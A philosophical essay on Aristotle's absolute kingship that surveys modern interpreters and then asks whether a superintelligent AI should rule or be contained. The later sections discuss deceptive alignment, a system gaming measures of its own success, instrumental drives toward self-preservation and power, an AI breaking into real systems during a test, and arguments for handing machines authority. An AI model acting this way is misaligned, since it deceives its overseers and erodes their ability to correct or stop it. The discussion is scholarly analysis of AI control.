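The long-standing charge that Aristotle contradicts himself about kingship depends largely on whether an absolute king's subjects are still citizens. Some scholars think they are, because ruling a city involves more than making the final decisions. Others think the subjects lose their citizenship, and conclude either that Aristotle knew this or that he should have ranked kingship lower. A good answer has to give the godlike man what he deserves and fit Aristotle's definition of a citizen as someone who shares in judging and holding office. It also has to leave the king's subjects better off, because a correct constitution aims at the common good.

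### Rights on both sides

In *Nature, Justice, and Rights in Aristotle's Politics* (1995), Fred Miller treats kingship as part of a general theory of justice. He argues that Aristotle's theory of justice supports individual rights, which are political but based in nature, although many scholars think that rights are alien to Aristotle. He applies the theory to kingship, aristocracy and polity, all of which aim at the common advantage. He also describes a "paradox of kingship", in which Aristotle seems to hold both that kingship is the best constitution and that in the best city every citizen exercises political virtue.

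In these terms, the city would violate the godlike man's rights if it made him take turns in office. But his subjects are free men, who normally have a right to share in government. Whether they can lose that right fairly depends on its basis. If every free man has a right to office simply because he is free, absolute kingship violates that right, however good the king is. Under proportional equality, though, each person has a right only to the share he merits compared with the others. When a man of incomparable merit appears, the others' share can fall to nothing without anyone having wronged them, just as a runner is not wronged when a faster one enters the race and wins the prize.

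The subjects would still have a right to a king who governs for their advantage. If the common advantage means the advantage of each citizen, as a theory of individual rights suggests, the king may not sacrifice a few of them to benefit the rest. But he controls the courts and the army, so nobody could enforce this right against him. Rights therefore help explain how the king's rule could be just, but not what would make his subjects citizens.

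Riesbeck points out that aristocracy raises much the same problem, because a few outstanding men may exclude others who could govern reasonably well. A satisfactory answer should therefore apply to aristocracies too, so it cannot rely entirely on how extraordinary the godlike man is.

### What the king leaves for others to do

Riesbeck argues in his 2012 dissertation, *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*, that free citizens willingly give one man supreme authority and continue to share in rule. In his 2016 book he translates *pambasileia* as "total kingship", because "absolute kingship" might suggest that nobody else takes part in ruling or that the king's authority is unconditional. Aristotle defines this king as *kurios* over all the common affairs, and Riesbeck takes the word loosely, to mean "in charge of", as a headmaster is in charge of everything that happens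 in a school without teaching every class.

Riesbeck therefore distinguishes being a citizen from having a particular degree of authority, which readers often confuse. Someone is a citizen if he shares in rule, but citizens can have very different amounts of authority. In Athens, for example, Solon divided the citizens into classes with different shares in government. Under an absolute king, the subjects would not make what Riesbeck calls "the most general decisions of law and policy" (quoted in a review of his work in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review), but they would carry out policy, hold offices under the king and consent to his reign.

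In an imaginary city with 1,000 citizens and 100 offices, for example, the king might take one office and let the citizens fill the other 99 in turn. The citizens would serve almost as often as before, so they would gain little of the leisure that Vander Waerdt thought a king would give them. The two defences of kingship are hard to combine, because subjects who take more part in government have less free time.

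Riesbeck thinks justice requires that citizens take part in politics, because free men must not be ruled as slaves are, for someone else's benefit. He therefore does not need the argument from leisure. He rejects both the view that taking part is good in itself and the view that it is only useful for getting other goods. Lockwood, in a review of Riesbeck's book, adds that on this account people can live well without political participation. A small share in government could then be enough for the king's subjects, as long as he respects them as free men.

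The reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review is less convinced. The Greek verb for ruling, *archein*, also means "to begin", and the reviewer worries that people who only carry out what somebody else has started are following rules, not ruling. If that counts as citizenship under a king, perhaps it is all that citizenship ever amounts to. This worry goes too far, because an Athenian juror did not start the cases he judged, and Aristotle counts him as a citizen. But a juror's verdict was final, and Aristotle says in III.1 that it would be ridiculous to deny that jurors and assembly members hold office, since they have the greatest authority in the city. He could not say this of jurors whose verdicts an absolute king could overturn.

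Riesbeck's argument works better with Aristotle's looser definition for cities like Sparta, which counts anyone who may hold a magistrate's post as a citizen. An absolute king could open such posts to his subjects. But Spartan magistrates held office under a law that nobody could set aside at will, while the king's judges would have only as much authority as he let them keep.

Buekenhout objects to Riesbeck's use of III.16, where Aristotle mentions officials whom a king appoints and friends who rule with him. The passage comes from the case against kingship, and Buekenhout thinks it shows instead that a ruler who has to share power with his equals is not a true king. He is right about where the passage comes from, but a king would still need helpers, since he cannot judge every lawsuit himself. It does not follow that these helpers are citizens. The king of Persia also governed through officials,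 and Aristotle thought of that king's subjects as slavish.

The subjects' consent does not make them citizens either. For Aristotle, it distinguishes a king from a tyrant, but non-Greek kings also have willing subjects. The Bryn Mawr reviewer notes that Riesbeck gives consent a surprisingly important role, and finds it too modern to suppose that a law becomes just partly because people agree to it.

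Lockwood also doubts that kings and tyrants were ever so easy to tell apart. Recent historians have found the distinction blurred in practice. The *Athenian Constitution* compares the reign of the tyrant Pisistratus to a golden age, and in *Politics* V.11 Aristotle advises tyrants to act more like kings if they want to last. Lockwood suggests that some apparent contradictions in Aristotle's account of monarchy may reflect this history. That could explain the half-tyrannical kings of III.14, but not the absolute king, because Aristotle did not take him from history.

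The weighted voting that Tangian (2026) finds in Aristotle would also leave the subjects a share in rule, but they could hold a third of the votes and still lose to the king every time. So a share is not enough, and Riesbeck's theory is convincing only if some of the citizens' decisions stand when the king would have decided differently.

### Inside or outside the city

Aristotle is inconsistent about the king's place in the city. In III.13 the godlike man is no longer a part of it, but in III.17 he seems to be a part that surpasses the whole. Carol Atack (2015) connects this with the old problem of how parts make up a city. In the *Conclusion* of a later book, she describes the king as a figure through whom Greek writers thought about the unity of the city and its relation to the cosmos. These writers usually contrasted one outstanding man with all the citizens together, which makes it natural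 to ask whether he is one of them.

Taken literally, the remark in III.17 that the king surpasses the whole describes something impossible, because the virtue of the whole city includes his own and so cannot be less than his. By "the whole" Aristotle must mean either the other citizens or the city as it would be without this man. A man can surpass the whole in that sense, and III.17 gives the same condition a few lines earlier, that his virtue exceeds that of all the others. Meeting this condition leaves open whether he belongs to the city.

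If the godlike man is still a part of the city, he is an overgrown part. In V.3 Aristotle imagines an animal with a foot four cubits long (about six feet) and a body of only two spans (about eighteen inches). Such an animal would die or might turn into another kind of animal. Aristotle uses the example to explain how constitutions change when one part of a city grows out of proportion. So a city that included the godlike man could survive, but as a different kind of community, and its members might no longer be citizens in the same sense.

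Jowett's translation makes the king himself the whole and the others his parts, which is the worst result for the subjects. In *Nicomachean Ethics* V.6, Aristotle says that nobody can, strictly speaking, be unjust to what is his own, and that a slave or a young child is like a part of oneself. If the subjects were such parts of the king, he could not treat them either justly or unjustly. But Aristotle says in *Politics* III.17 that the king's rule is just, so this cannot be quite what he means.

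The king could also stand outside the city. In I.2 Aristotle says that anyone who cannot live in a community, or is so self-sufficient that he does not need to, is no part of a city and must be "either a beast or a god". Buekenhout thinks this anticipates the godlike man. This reading fits III.13 well, and the others could still be fellow citizens, because they would be the city's only members. They might run their own courts and markets under the king, as Greek cities did under Alexander. But a constitution is above all an arrangement of the office with final authority, and the king would hold that authority from outside the city, so the citizens would govern themselves only in minor matters.

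Atack avoids having to choose because she doubts that Aristotle was recommending this king. In her book, she treats absolute kingship as a counterfactual device that Aristotle developed to explore how democracy benefits from the knowledge of many people. One man could replace the assembly only if he had all the judgement spread among its members, and imagining him shows how much they contribute. This reading fits III.13 well as a sequel to the argument about the shared feast. It explains less well Aristotle's claim that the city would wrong the godlike man by treating him as an equal, because that claim is about what he deserves, not what the citizens know.

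### Kings and statesmen

Buekenhout accepts that an absolute king's subjects have no share in rule, and thinks this is Aristotle's point. In Plato's *Statesman*, the visitor from Elea says that king, statesman, slave-master and household manager practise the same art, and that a large household is no different from a small city. Aristotle rejects this at the start of the *Politics*. In Book I he describes how a master rules slaves and how a man rules his wife and children, but leaves kings for Book III. Buekenhout argues that the passages on the godlike man complete this account by showing how kingly rule differs from political rule.

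Buekenhout's evidence is that whenever Aristotle mentions the godlike man, he also mentions people who take turns in office, in the same passage or just before or after it. On this interpretation, Aristotle's main point is that the king's rule is a different kind of rule from theirs and would be just if such a man appeared, not that it is better. Aristotle takes free people ruling in turn under law as the standard and allows the godlike man as an exception, whereas Plato takes the ideal ruler as the standard and treats law as a substitute when there is no such ruler. But Buekenhout says that the king, because he alone has power, seems to put an end to the city as a political community.

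This is consistent with Aristotle's treatment of kingship as a form of the best constitution, because he never says that every such form requires political rule. In III.18 he says that the best constitution is one where a single man, a whole family or a multitude surpasses the rest in virtue. Buekenhout takes the first two to be kingships and the third an aristocracy, whose members take turns ruling. On this reading, the best constitution can exist with or without political rule.

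Aristotle may also say more about the subjects in III.18 than Buekenhout allows. In the translation Buekenhout uses, the chapter mentions people who can both rule and be ruled for the sake of the most desirable life, and he applies this only to the aristocracy. Jowett's version has rulers who are fit to rule and subjects who are fit to be ruled, so that they attain that life. The Greek can mean this. If Jowett is right, Aristotle does say that a king's subjects benefit from his rule, although he does not say so in any of the five passages Buekenhout examines. The subjects would live the best life by being ruled well, even if they were not full citizens.

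Buekenhout also has to explain why Aristotle calls the king's ability "political". He answers that the word has a wider and a narrower sense. In III.17 Aristotle uses "political leadership" for kings but "political rule" for aristocrats, and only the second means that people share power. He replies similarly to Bruno Langmeier, who argued in 2018 that absolute kingship is a lawful constitution because the king is himself a law. Buekenhout's reply is that the absolute king stands above the laws, while rulers in an ordinary city are subject to them. This reply seems right, since "a law" in III.13 means that no other law binds the man.

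A more serious difficulty is that Aristotle ranks kingship first in *Politics* IV.2 and *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10, which suggests it is better than aristocracy, not merely different. Buekenhout points out that Aristotle prefers aristocracy in *Politics* III.15 and seems to call it best in *Eudemian Ethics* VII.9, although some translators omit that word. He thinks the ranking in IV.2 comes from Plato, who ranked six constitutions by how closely they resembled a seventh, the rule of the man with perfect knowledge. Plato put lawful kingship first because a lawful king most resembled that man. Aristotle kept the order but had no seventh constitution to justify it.

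That is a plausible account of IV.2, but it does not cover the passage in the *Ethics*. Buekenhout suggests that Aristotle inferred there that kingship is best from his belief that tyranny is worst. Richard Kraut gives a better reason, that a single ruler avoids the disagreements that could arise among several. Buekenhout replies that in III.15 Aristotle supposes equally good men and prefers several of them to one because they are harder to corrupt. But good men can still disagree about whether to build a harbour. Still, Kraut's reason is modest, and would hardly persuade free citizens to give up governing themselves if they had a choice.

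Of these scholars, Buekenhout explains most clearly why Aristotle saw no contradiction in describing a king without citizens under him. He says less about why good people would gladly accept such a king. If the point were only that kings and statesmen rule differently, a father or a Persian king would illustrate it just as well. Aristotle needs a godlike man because nobody else could justly rule free people in this way, so he is also making a claim about what they would owe such a man.

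### What good citizens would lose

Mittiga (2020), in *Ranking the Regimes in Aristotle's Politics*, tries to settle which constitution Aristotle thinks best by finding the principles he uses to compare them. He identifies four:

- The supremacy of virtue: virtue has the strongest claim to power.
- Numbers: a constitution with more virtuous citizens is better than one with fewer.
- Equality: people who are equal should have equal shares.
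- Stability: a constitution should be able to last.

Mittiga denies that the rule of a godlike man is the best constitution, and he wonders whether it is a constitution at all. He ranks the aristocracy of Books VII and VIII first, because all its citizens are good and share power. He ranks kingship below even the less perfect kinds of aristocracy, because it has fewer virtuous people.

Aristotle's principles count less against the king when a godlike man appears among 1,000 good citizens. The supremacy of virtue supports giving him power, though Mittiga says this principle determines only what is most just, not what is most worth choosing. Equality is no obstacle, because the citizens are equal to one another and equally have no share. Stability depends on the citizens' attitude, since Aristotle says in IV.9 that a well-mixed constitution lasts because no part of the city even wants a different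 one. Subjects who obeyed gladly would meet this condition while the king lived, but it would be hard to meet again when he died.

The principle about numbers is therefore decisive. If the citizens remain good without ruling, the city has 1,001 virtuous people whether or not the man becomes king, and the principle gives no reason to refuse him. If people need to rule to become or remain good, his reign could leave the city with only one virtuous person.

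Even then, a ranking of constitutions does not settle what this city should do. A city of 1,000 good citizens with no godlike man might well be better than a kingdom, but once he has appeared, the citizens can return to being such a city only by sending him away. Oliveira, in *The Aristotelian Theory of Regimes and the Problem of Kingship in Politics*, similarly finds a defence of kingship as the best form of government in certain circumstances. Someone could agree with Mittiga that aristocracy is the better constitution in general and still think these citizens should obey him.

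Bielskis argues that people must rule to be fully good. He starts from *Politics* VII.8, where Aristotle describes the city as an association of people who are alike, aiming at the best life, which consists in exercising virtue. Since practical wisdom belongs to the ruler alone, a good citizen can be a fully good man only when he is ruling. Taking turns at ruling teaches citizens practical wisdom and then lets them use it. Bielskis concludes that a polity is the best of the correct constitutions because it gives the most people this opportunity.

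He recognises that a king could give his subjects administrative and judicial work, as Riesbeck supposes, but thinks they would still be second-class citizens. He also denies that monarchy must be the best constitution if the best man ought to rule. In his view, a city where many excellent people govern together would be better than one with a single excellent ruler. This is close to Mittiga's principle about numbers, and Bielskis's account of practical wisdom gives a reason for it.

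Bielskis says openly that he is asking what follows from Aristotle's main principles, and he is willing to discard passages that conflict with them. Even so, these principles support the aristocracy of Book VII better than a polity. In III.7 Aristotle says that one man or a few may be outstanding in virtue, but that it is hard for a large number to be accomplished in every virtue. Most of a polity's citizens would therefore not be fully good men even when they held office. In the aristocracy of Book VII, all the citizens are good and rule in turn, though Aristotle keeps the citizen body small by excluding craftsmen and labourers, an exclusion Bielskis rejects.

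Bielskis also uses IV.11 to argue against monarchy as an extreme form of inequality. Aristotle says there that people with too much beauty, strength, wealth or noble birth find it hard to follow reason, and that the very rich never learn to obey. But this argument does not apply to the godlike man, because Aristotle does not include virtue in the list and the godlike man follows reason by definition. Since Bielskis agrees that the excellent should rule, he also has no clear answer to the complaint that the city would wrong this man by making him take turns ruling.

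### The three tests together

| | Justice to the king | Good of the ruled | Definition of a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | His merit gives him a right to rule | They have a right to good government but cannot enforce it | The difficulty remains, since they have no share in rule |
| Riesbeck | He has supreme authority | He respects them as free people, who can live well without high office | They hold lesser offices, without the last word |
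| Buekenhout | It is just for him to rule | Benefit to them is not the reason for his rule | They are not citizens in the usual sense |
| Mittiga | His virtue has the strongest claim | Aristocracy is generally better for them | Shared rule among good people is the best case |
| Bielskis | No clear answer | They need a turn in office to be fully good | Taking turns keeps the definition intact |

No one does well on all three. Miller, Riesbeck and Buekenhout can explain why the man deserves to rule, but they have more trouble explaining the position of his subjects. Bielskis explains the subjects' position better but has more trouble explaining why the man deserves to rule. Mittiga appears to do well because he ranks constitutions in general, and so does not have to say what good citizens should do about a godlike man already living among them.

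Riesbeck comes closest to passing all three tests, but his solution depends on how much the king lets other people decide. Suppose a court acquits a man whom the king thinks guilty. If the verdict stands, the jurors share in rule, but the king no longer governs everything according to his own will. If he can reverse it, he has absolute power and the jurors are only advising him. He might promise never to interfere, but then the jurors' authority would come from his promise rather than from the constitution.

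Buekenhout therefore seems right that the subjects of a truly absolute king are not citizens in Aristotle's usual sense. But if Bielskis is also right that people become fully good by governing, the godlike man would know this and want it for them. He would then have a reason to leave the courts and most offices to his subjects, and to let their decisions stand even when he could have made better ones. They would live much as citizens do, though he could take their offices back whenever he thought it best.

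## Whether a superhuman artificial intellect should rule or be contained

Aristotle did not expect to meet a godlike man, and Sidney thought that nobody ever would. Some recent writers consider a superior that people might build, a superintelligence that far exceeds human beings in almost every kind of thinking. They ask whether it should have authority over people or remain under theirs. A few of them draw on Aristotle's table of constitutions and his account of citizenship, but not on his discussion of the godlike man.

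### What the table of six constitutions leaves out

Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), sorts possible futures into Aristotle's six constitutions. If one system, or the organisation that controls it, gains overwhelming intelligence, Inoue counts this as rule by one, which is a monarchy if the system is aligned, meaning its goals agree with human values, and a tyranny if it is not. If several states or companies compete with their own systems, the likely result is oligarchy. A network in which many AI systems, people and firms depend on one another is a polity, or mob rule when they fail to coordinate. Inoue considers such a network the most desirable future.

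Inoue does not discuss III.13–17, and the table cannot replace those chapters because it records only how many rule and for whose good. Suppose one aligned system applies statutes that a parliament can amend, while another overrides any parliament whenever it sees a better course. Inoue's table classes both as monarchies, but Aristotle would distinguish them as sharply as he does a Spartan general and an absolute king. The table also omits whether the subjects obey willingly and what entitles the ruler to rule.

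Alignment, as Inoue describes it, would not be enough to make a system a king either. An aligned system reaches a compromise with human values and takes people's welfare into account. But a slave-master also takes his slaves' welfare into account, and Aristotle calls that despotic rule. A system that kept people healthy only because it needed them would be their master. And when an organisation controls the system, its members are the rulers. If a dozen members use the system to rule for their own profit, they are an oligarchy with a very effective means of ruling.

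### An instrument for citizens who take turns

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, argue that AI systems should be "intelligent tools" in the hands of democratic citizens. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle remarks that if shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre by themselves, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. Ober and Tasioulas take from Book I the idea of a tool that starts work only after people have chosen the ends and the right means.

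Ober and Tasioulas think AI tools could make something like Athenian democracy possible in a large state. AI could draw a random sample of citizens to serve as a council, give everyone in a much larger assembly the same information in whatever form each finds clearest, and measure support for rival proposals before a vote. The citizens would still decide, but Ober and Tasioulas worry that important decisions might instead be left to the AI system as the expert, or that a small elite might monopolise it. They also propose a human right to a human decision on serious matters, such as a prison sentence or a loan. This right would either forbid machines from making these decisions or let people opt out or appeal.

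Ober and Tasioulas do not discuss III.13–17, and their case for shared rule does not allow the exception that Aristotle makes there. They grant that some citizens are wiser than others, but hold that everyone eligible for citizenship has reached a threshold of rational ability, and that respect for this ability requires shared decisions. Above that threshold, even great superiority gives no one a stronger claim to rule. Aristotle would probably reply that this repeats the democrats' mistake in III.9 of treating people who are equal in one respect as equal in all. Many modern readers will prefer the threshold, but adopting it means giving up Aristotle's theory of fair shares.

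They also oppose building a machine with the full range of human reason. They argue that people who built one and used it as a tool would repeat Aristotle's error about natural slaves. For the same reason, they think it is morally misguided to discuss such a being as a problem of "control".

### Authority without comparison

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is also concerned with a superiority that admits of no comparison, though he does not discuss Aristotle. He thinks theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind. To find out what depends on this assumption, he imagines a superintelligent system with one limited public task, such as checking that states keep a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must periodically renew its authority.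 Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so whatever goes wrong does not come from a hostile machine.

He tests this arrangement on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
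| Subsidiarity | The system acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better institutions might cure |
| Resilience | Government survives if the system fails | Structural failure that better institutions might cure |
| Accountability | The system answers for its actions and faces sanctions | Failure that technical progress might cure |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might cure, though this is disputed |

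Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would appear in any version of the arrangement. Subsidiarity fails because legislatures that saw the system do one job well would have good reason to keep giving it more. Firmer legal limits might slow this down. Resilience fails because everything depends on a single system, and having several systems that check one another might help.

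Legitimacy is a harder problem. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect from reasoning that they could not follow even if they could see all of it. Better tools would solve only the first problem. The philosopher John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only if citizens could accept the reasons for it, but his theory has no account of what counts as a reason when nobody can understand it.

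Rost takes the idea of non-domination from Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if he never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that has the power, for example by replacing its officials or narrowing their duties. But a superhuman intellect's power comes from being so much more capable than everyone else, and no reform of the office removes that. Someone therefore has to work out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a party that can outthink all its critics, and Rost does not think existing theory has done this.

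When one safeguard on an ordinary institution fails, another can still work. A central bank may explain itself badly, for example, but legislators can still question and replace its governor. Rost argues that under a superintelligence several of these safeguards would fail together, because they all depend on someone being able to judge how well it is doing.

Rost considers the objection that an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail his tests because he took them from democratic theory. He replies that central banks, courts and the European Union get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it would not persuade a defender of absolute kingship, who rejects some of them. In III.13, for example, Aristotle likens citizens who insist on contesting the godlike man's decisions to people claiming to rule over Zeus. Aristotle and Rost agree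 that the usual rules of shared government stop working when one party is incomparably superior to the others. Aristotle infers that the superior party should rule, whereas Rost infers that nobody has yet shown how it could do so legitimately. They differ partly because Aristotle's man has surpassing virtue by definition, while Rost's system merely tries to do its job.

### The case for handing over power

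An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, defends giving authority to machines if they are the right kind. It responds to people who fear that AI systems will take over one institution after another until humans have no hold on power. The writer shares some of this worry but thinks the main danger is handing power to the wrong systems, such as ones that roughly copy present human values and tidy up the inconsistencies. The essay recommends systems that do moral philosophy deeply and carefully, work out what is best and then do it, even if this differs greatly from what people do now. Otherwise, it argues, people risk serious moral errors.

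Aristotle's own moral errors support this case. He defended slavery and thought women unfit to govern. A ruler that faithfully copied the values of fourth-century Athens would have preserved both opinions, perhaps for centuries. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad and cannot easily tell which. *Living with artificial intelligence*, an article from the University of Cambridge, argues that people do rather poorly by the standards they would want a powerful machine to meet, so the machine ought to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman.

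A machine with better moral judgement could persuade people instead of ruling them. Rost cites David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert is entitled to be the boss. But persuasion can be slow, and the people who suffer from a moral error often have no vote. A slave in Athens would have had good reason to prefer a just king to an assembly that might take centuries to free him. The argument for handing over power is therefore strongest where the citizens are seriously wronging somebody else. It still requires a ruler that is morally better and that other people can recognise as such, as Aristotle requires of his godlike man.

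### Surpassing cleverness

Aristotle never considered whether a thinking machine should be king. A reader can still apply his conditions for absolute kingship to one, but the conclusions are inferences, not his opinions.

The most important condition is virtue. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12 (1144a23–28), Aristotle describes cleverness (*deinotēs*) as skill in doing whatever leads to a given goal. It is praiseworthy if the goal is noble and mere villainy if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires good character, because virtue makes the goal right. In VI.13 he adds that good natural tendencies without understanding can do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight falls heavily.

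People usually define superintelligence by what it can do, so a superintelligent system is surpassingly clever by definition but may have no virtue. Ober and Tasioulas criticize AI researchers on these grounds when they treat intelligence as skill in reaching any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about a system that would exterminate humanity to make more paper clips. Such a system would be extremely clever in Aristotle's sense. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that a machine with the full range of human thought could be so morally obtuse. They may be right, since that range includes moral reasoning, but a machine with only a narrow set of skills could still be dangerous.

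Suppose a company tests how well a system can break into computers. The testers tell it that all its targets are simulated, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake. There are signs that the targets are real, but the system gives them little weight and breaks in. It could do this without deceiving anyone or intending harm. For Aristotle, noticing the particular fact that should make one stop is a large part of practical wisdom. The system would be skilled at the task but poor at seeing its situation, much like Aristotle's example of a strong body without sight.

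Whether any machine could have virtue is a separate question. Ober and Tasioulas quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, who say that a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a robot doing the same work does not, because it has no fear of death. This is close to Aristotle's view that virtue involves feeling as well as action. But in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8 he finds it absurd to imagine the gods keeping contracts or bravely facing danger, and he does not think less of them for it. So a being could lack human virtues and still be superior. If it ruled, its subjects would need to know whether it would keep choosing good ends when nobody could make it do so. A just man's settled character gives his subjects some assurance of this, but a machine's subjects would need a different kind.

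### Showing superiority to the ruled

In VII.14 Aristotle requires that the rulers' superiority be evident to their subjects. A machine could easily show its cleverness by solving problems that nobody else can. Goodness is harder to show, because a clever system with bad goals would have good reason to behave well while people could still stop it. Rost mentions this possibility as "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears aligned while people evaluate it and pursues other goals afterwards. People could therefore have overwhelming evidence of a machine's ability but very little evidence of the goodness that would entitle it to rule.

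Subjects would not need to understand everything the ruler does. In III.4 Aristotle requires only true opinion of them and reserves practical wisdom for the ruler. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper on rule by algorithms, similarly argues that secrecy or obscurity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate its duties to the public. On either view, people could accept decisions they cannot understand, as long as they have some other way to tell whether the ruler is good.

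A superhuman AI's claim to rule would best rest on its record. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of government by AI, but that it weakens as the gap in ability between the AI and the people it governs grows. A far superior system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success and influence the measurements.

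This exposes a difficulty in Aristotle's theory. The godlike man must be beyond comparison with his subjects, yet they must be able to see that he is better. They may manage this when the ruler is a human being of the same stock, since they know from their own lives what courage and fairness look like. Their experience helps less when the ruler is less like them.

### Willing subjects and the common good

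Aristotle says that a king is no longer a king once his subjects stop wanting him. Their obedience is evidence about his rule because they could withdraw it. If a machine were so powerful that refusing to obey it would change nothing, an observer could no longer tell whether people obeyed gladly or out of resignation. A very persuasive machine could also make people glad to obey, as Xenophon's Cyrus meant to do with his robes.

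Absolute rule might even come about without anyone choosing it. Rost describes legislatures that lawfully delegate one task after another to the system because it performs each better than they do. Aristotle's heroic kings gained power in a similar way, from willing subjects in return for their services. But the people who gave a king authority for one service did not thereby decide to be ruled in everything.

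A machine seems to have some advantage over a man in serving the common good, because it has no appetite for luxury and no unfit son to put on the throne. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.10, the true king looks to his subjects' benefit because he lacks nothing himself. Inoue, however, relies on instrumental convergence, the theory that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire power. If that is right, a machine may have no use for wealth as such and still compete with people for resources. The problem of succession also partly remains, because somebody or something has to decide when a new version replaces the old one.

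The machine would also have to know what the common good is. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, retell an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. They object to treating AI as a way to discover the will of the people, because they think this will does not exist independently of the polls, elections and debates that represent it. They conclude that a machine's summary of opinion should guide discussion and never bind anyone. This counts against a ruler that claims to carry out the people's wishes. A ruler that aims at their good, as Aristotle's king does, could accept the argument. But if part of people's good is to deliberate and decide for themselves, as Ober and Tasioulas believe, a machine that made every decision well would still deprive them of that part.

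### Ruling alone or giving advice

Keyt's test requires an absolute king to be better than every group that could rule, including groups he belongs to. For an artificial intellect, the important comparison is between the machine ruling alone and people ruling with its advice.

Suppose that a system working alone decides 95 cases out of 100 correctly. In a mixed government, the citizens hear its advice and overrule it ten times, correcting four mistakes and reversing six good decisions. The mixed government then gets 93 cases right, two fewer than the system alone. Many people would accept that loss for the sake of governing themselves, especially if one of the four mistakes they caught would have been a disaster. But if the system errs only once in 1,000 cases, citizens who overrule it will nearly always make things worse. The case for a mixed government then has to rest on the value of self-rule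 or on doubts about whether the system is that reliable.

Aristotle refused to make the godlike man an adviser because he thought it would wrong such a man to put him under his inferiors, not because of concerns about accuracy. If a superhuman machine is a tool, it has no honour to lose, and people may take its advice and keep the decision without wronging anyone. If it has interests and moral standing of its own, Aristotle's objection applies, along with the worry about slavery that Ober and Tasioulas raise. So the more closely the machine fits Aristotle's description of a person who is owed office, the harder it is to justify treating it as a tool.

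### The law or the man

The opponents of kingship in III.16 wanted to be ruled by reason without desire, which a machine may seem to offer. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated systems which remove officials' discretion achieve the rule of law more completely than officials can. For example, people whose benefits are set by a fixed formula do not have to please the clerk.

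A machine that applies a published formula is still a form of law, so it handles unforeseen cases poorly and carries any bias of the class that wrote the formula. A superintelligence would instead attract people because it could find the right answer in each particular case, as the supporters of kingship in III.15 said the best man could. Ober and Tasioulas object that algorithms cannot replace practical wisdom because they apply rules mechanically. This is a good objection to programs whose rules people wrote in advance, but it is less convincing against systems that learn from examples, since these can respond to details that nobody thought to list.

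A superhuman artificial intellect would not be swayed by anger or bribes, but any goals it had could bias its judgement as desire does. Law is free of desire because it has no aims. A machine that decided each case as it arose would also have information about who stood to gain, which a lawgiver does not have.

A superhuman artificial intellect would escape one of the objections to a human king, that he has only two eyes and two hands, because a single system could judge a million cases at once. But this makes Aristotle's argument about corruption more serious. Many judges are safer than one because they do not usually all go wrong together. A million copies of the same system share whatever fault it has, so in this respect they are no safer than one judge.

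In these respects, a superintelligence with discretion is closer to the man than to the law. Its resemblance to law depends on whether citizens can still read and change its rules.

### Banishing a citizen and limiting a machine

If people decide not to let the machine rule, they have to contain it by restricting what it may do and keeping the power to stop it. Containment looks like a modern form of ostracism, since both protect a community from something too powerful for it. The main difference is that an ostracised Athenian lost his home and his part in public life for ten years, while a machine has no home or public role to lose until people give it one.

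Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, supports this distinction. He accepts that legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with companies and even a river, but argues that none has to and none should at present. He distinguishes companies, which are groups of people, from AI systems, which people make. Treating AI systems as persons could let their makers escape blame, for instance by telling an injured pedestrian to sue a car that owns nothing. Chesterman allows that superintelligence might force lawyers to reconsider. Until a machine has a claim of its own, however, limiting it wrongs nobody in the way that banishment wronged Aristides.

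A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, raises the concern that people may create the "beast or a god" of Book I, who has no part in a city. Aristotle's godlike man poses a harder problem because he lives among the citizens, who must either send him away or obey him. Citizens can also use a machine's work without giving it authority. This makes containment more like Spartan kingship than ostracism, since the Spartans kept their kings as generals and left murder trials to others. Aristotle's rule that a lawful king's guard should be weaker than the people as a whole also applies to any force the machine commands.

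A mistaken ostracism was also easier to correct than giving absolute power to the wrong machine would be. The Athenians ostracized Aristides but recalled him when Xerxes invaded. People who withhold power from a good machine can likewise change their minds, though they will have lost its help until then. If they give absolute power to a bad one, they may never get it back, and unlike a human king it need not die. This is a strong reason to withhold the power when people cannot tell whether a machine is good.

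Containment shares a weakness with ostracism, which removed a man from one city but left him free to serve elsewhere, as Themistocles served the king of Persia after the Athenians ostracised him. Similarly, one country's limits do not bind a rival that builds the same machine. To prevent this, nations could agree that human beings must always keep control. That rule would apply however good the machine was, so it would exclude Aristotle's exception, and he would object if everyone could see that the machine was good. Brito, who advised cities to rely on law because the best men are so rare, would probably have found the rule sensible.

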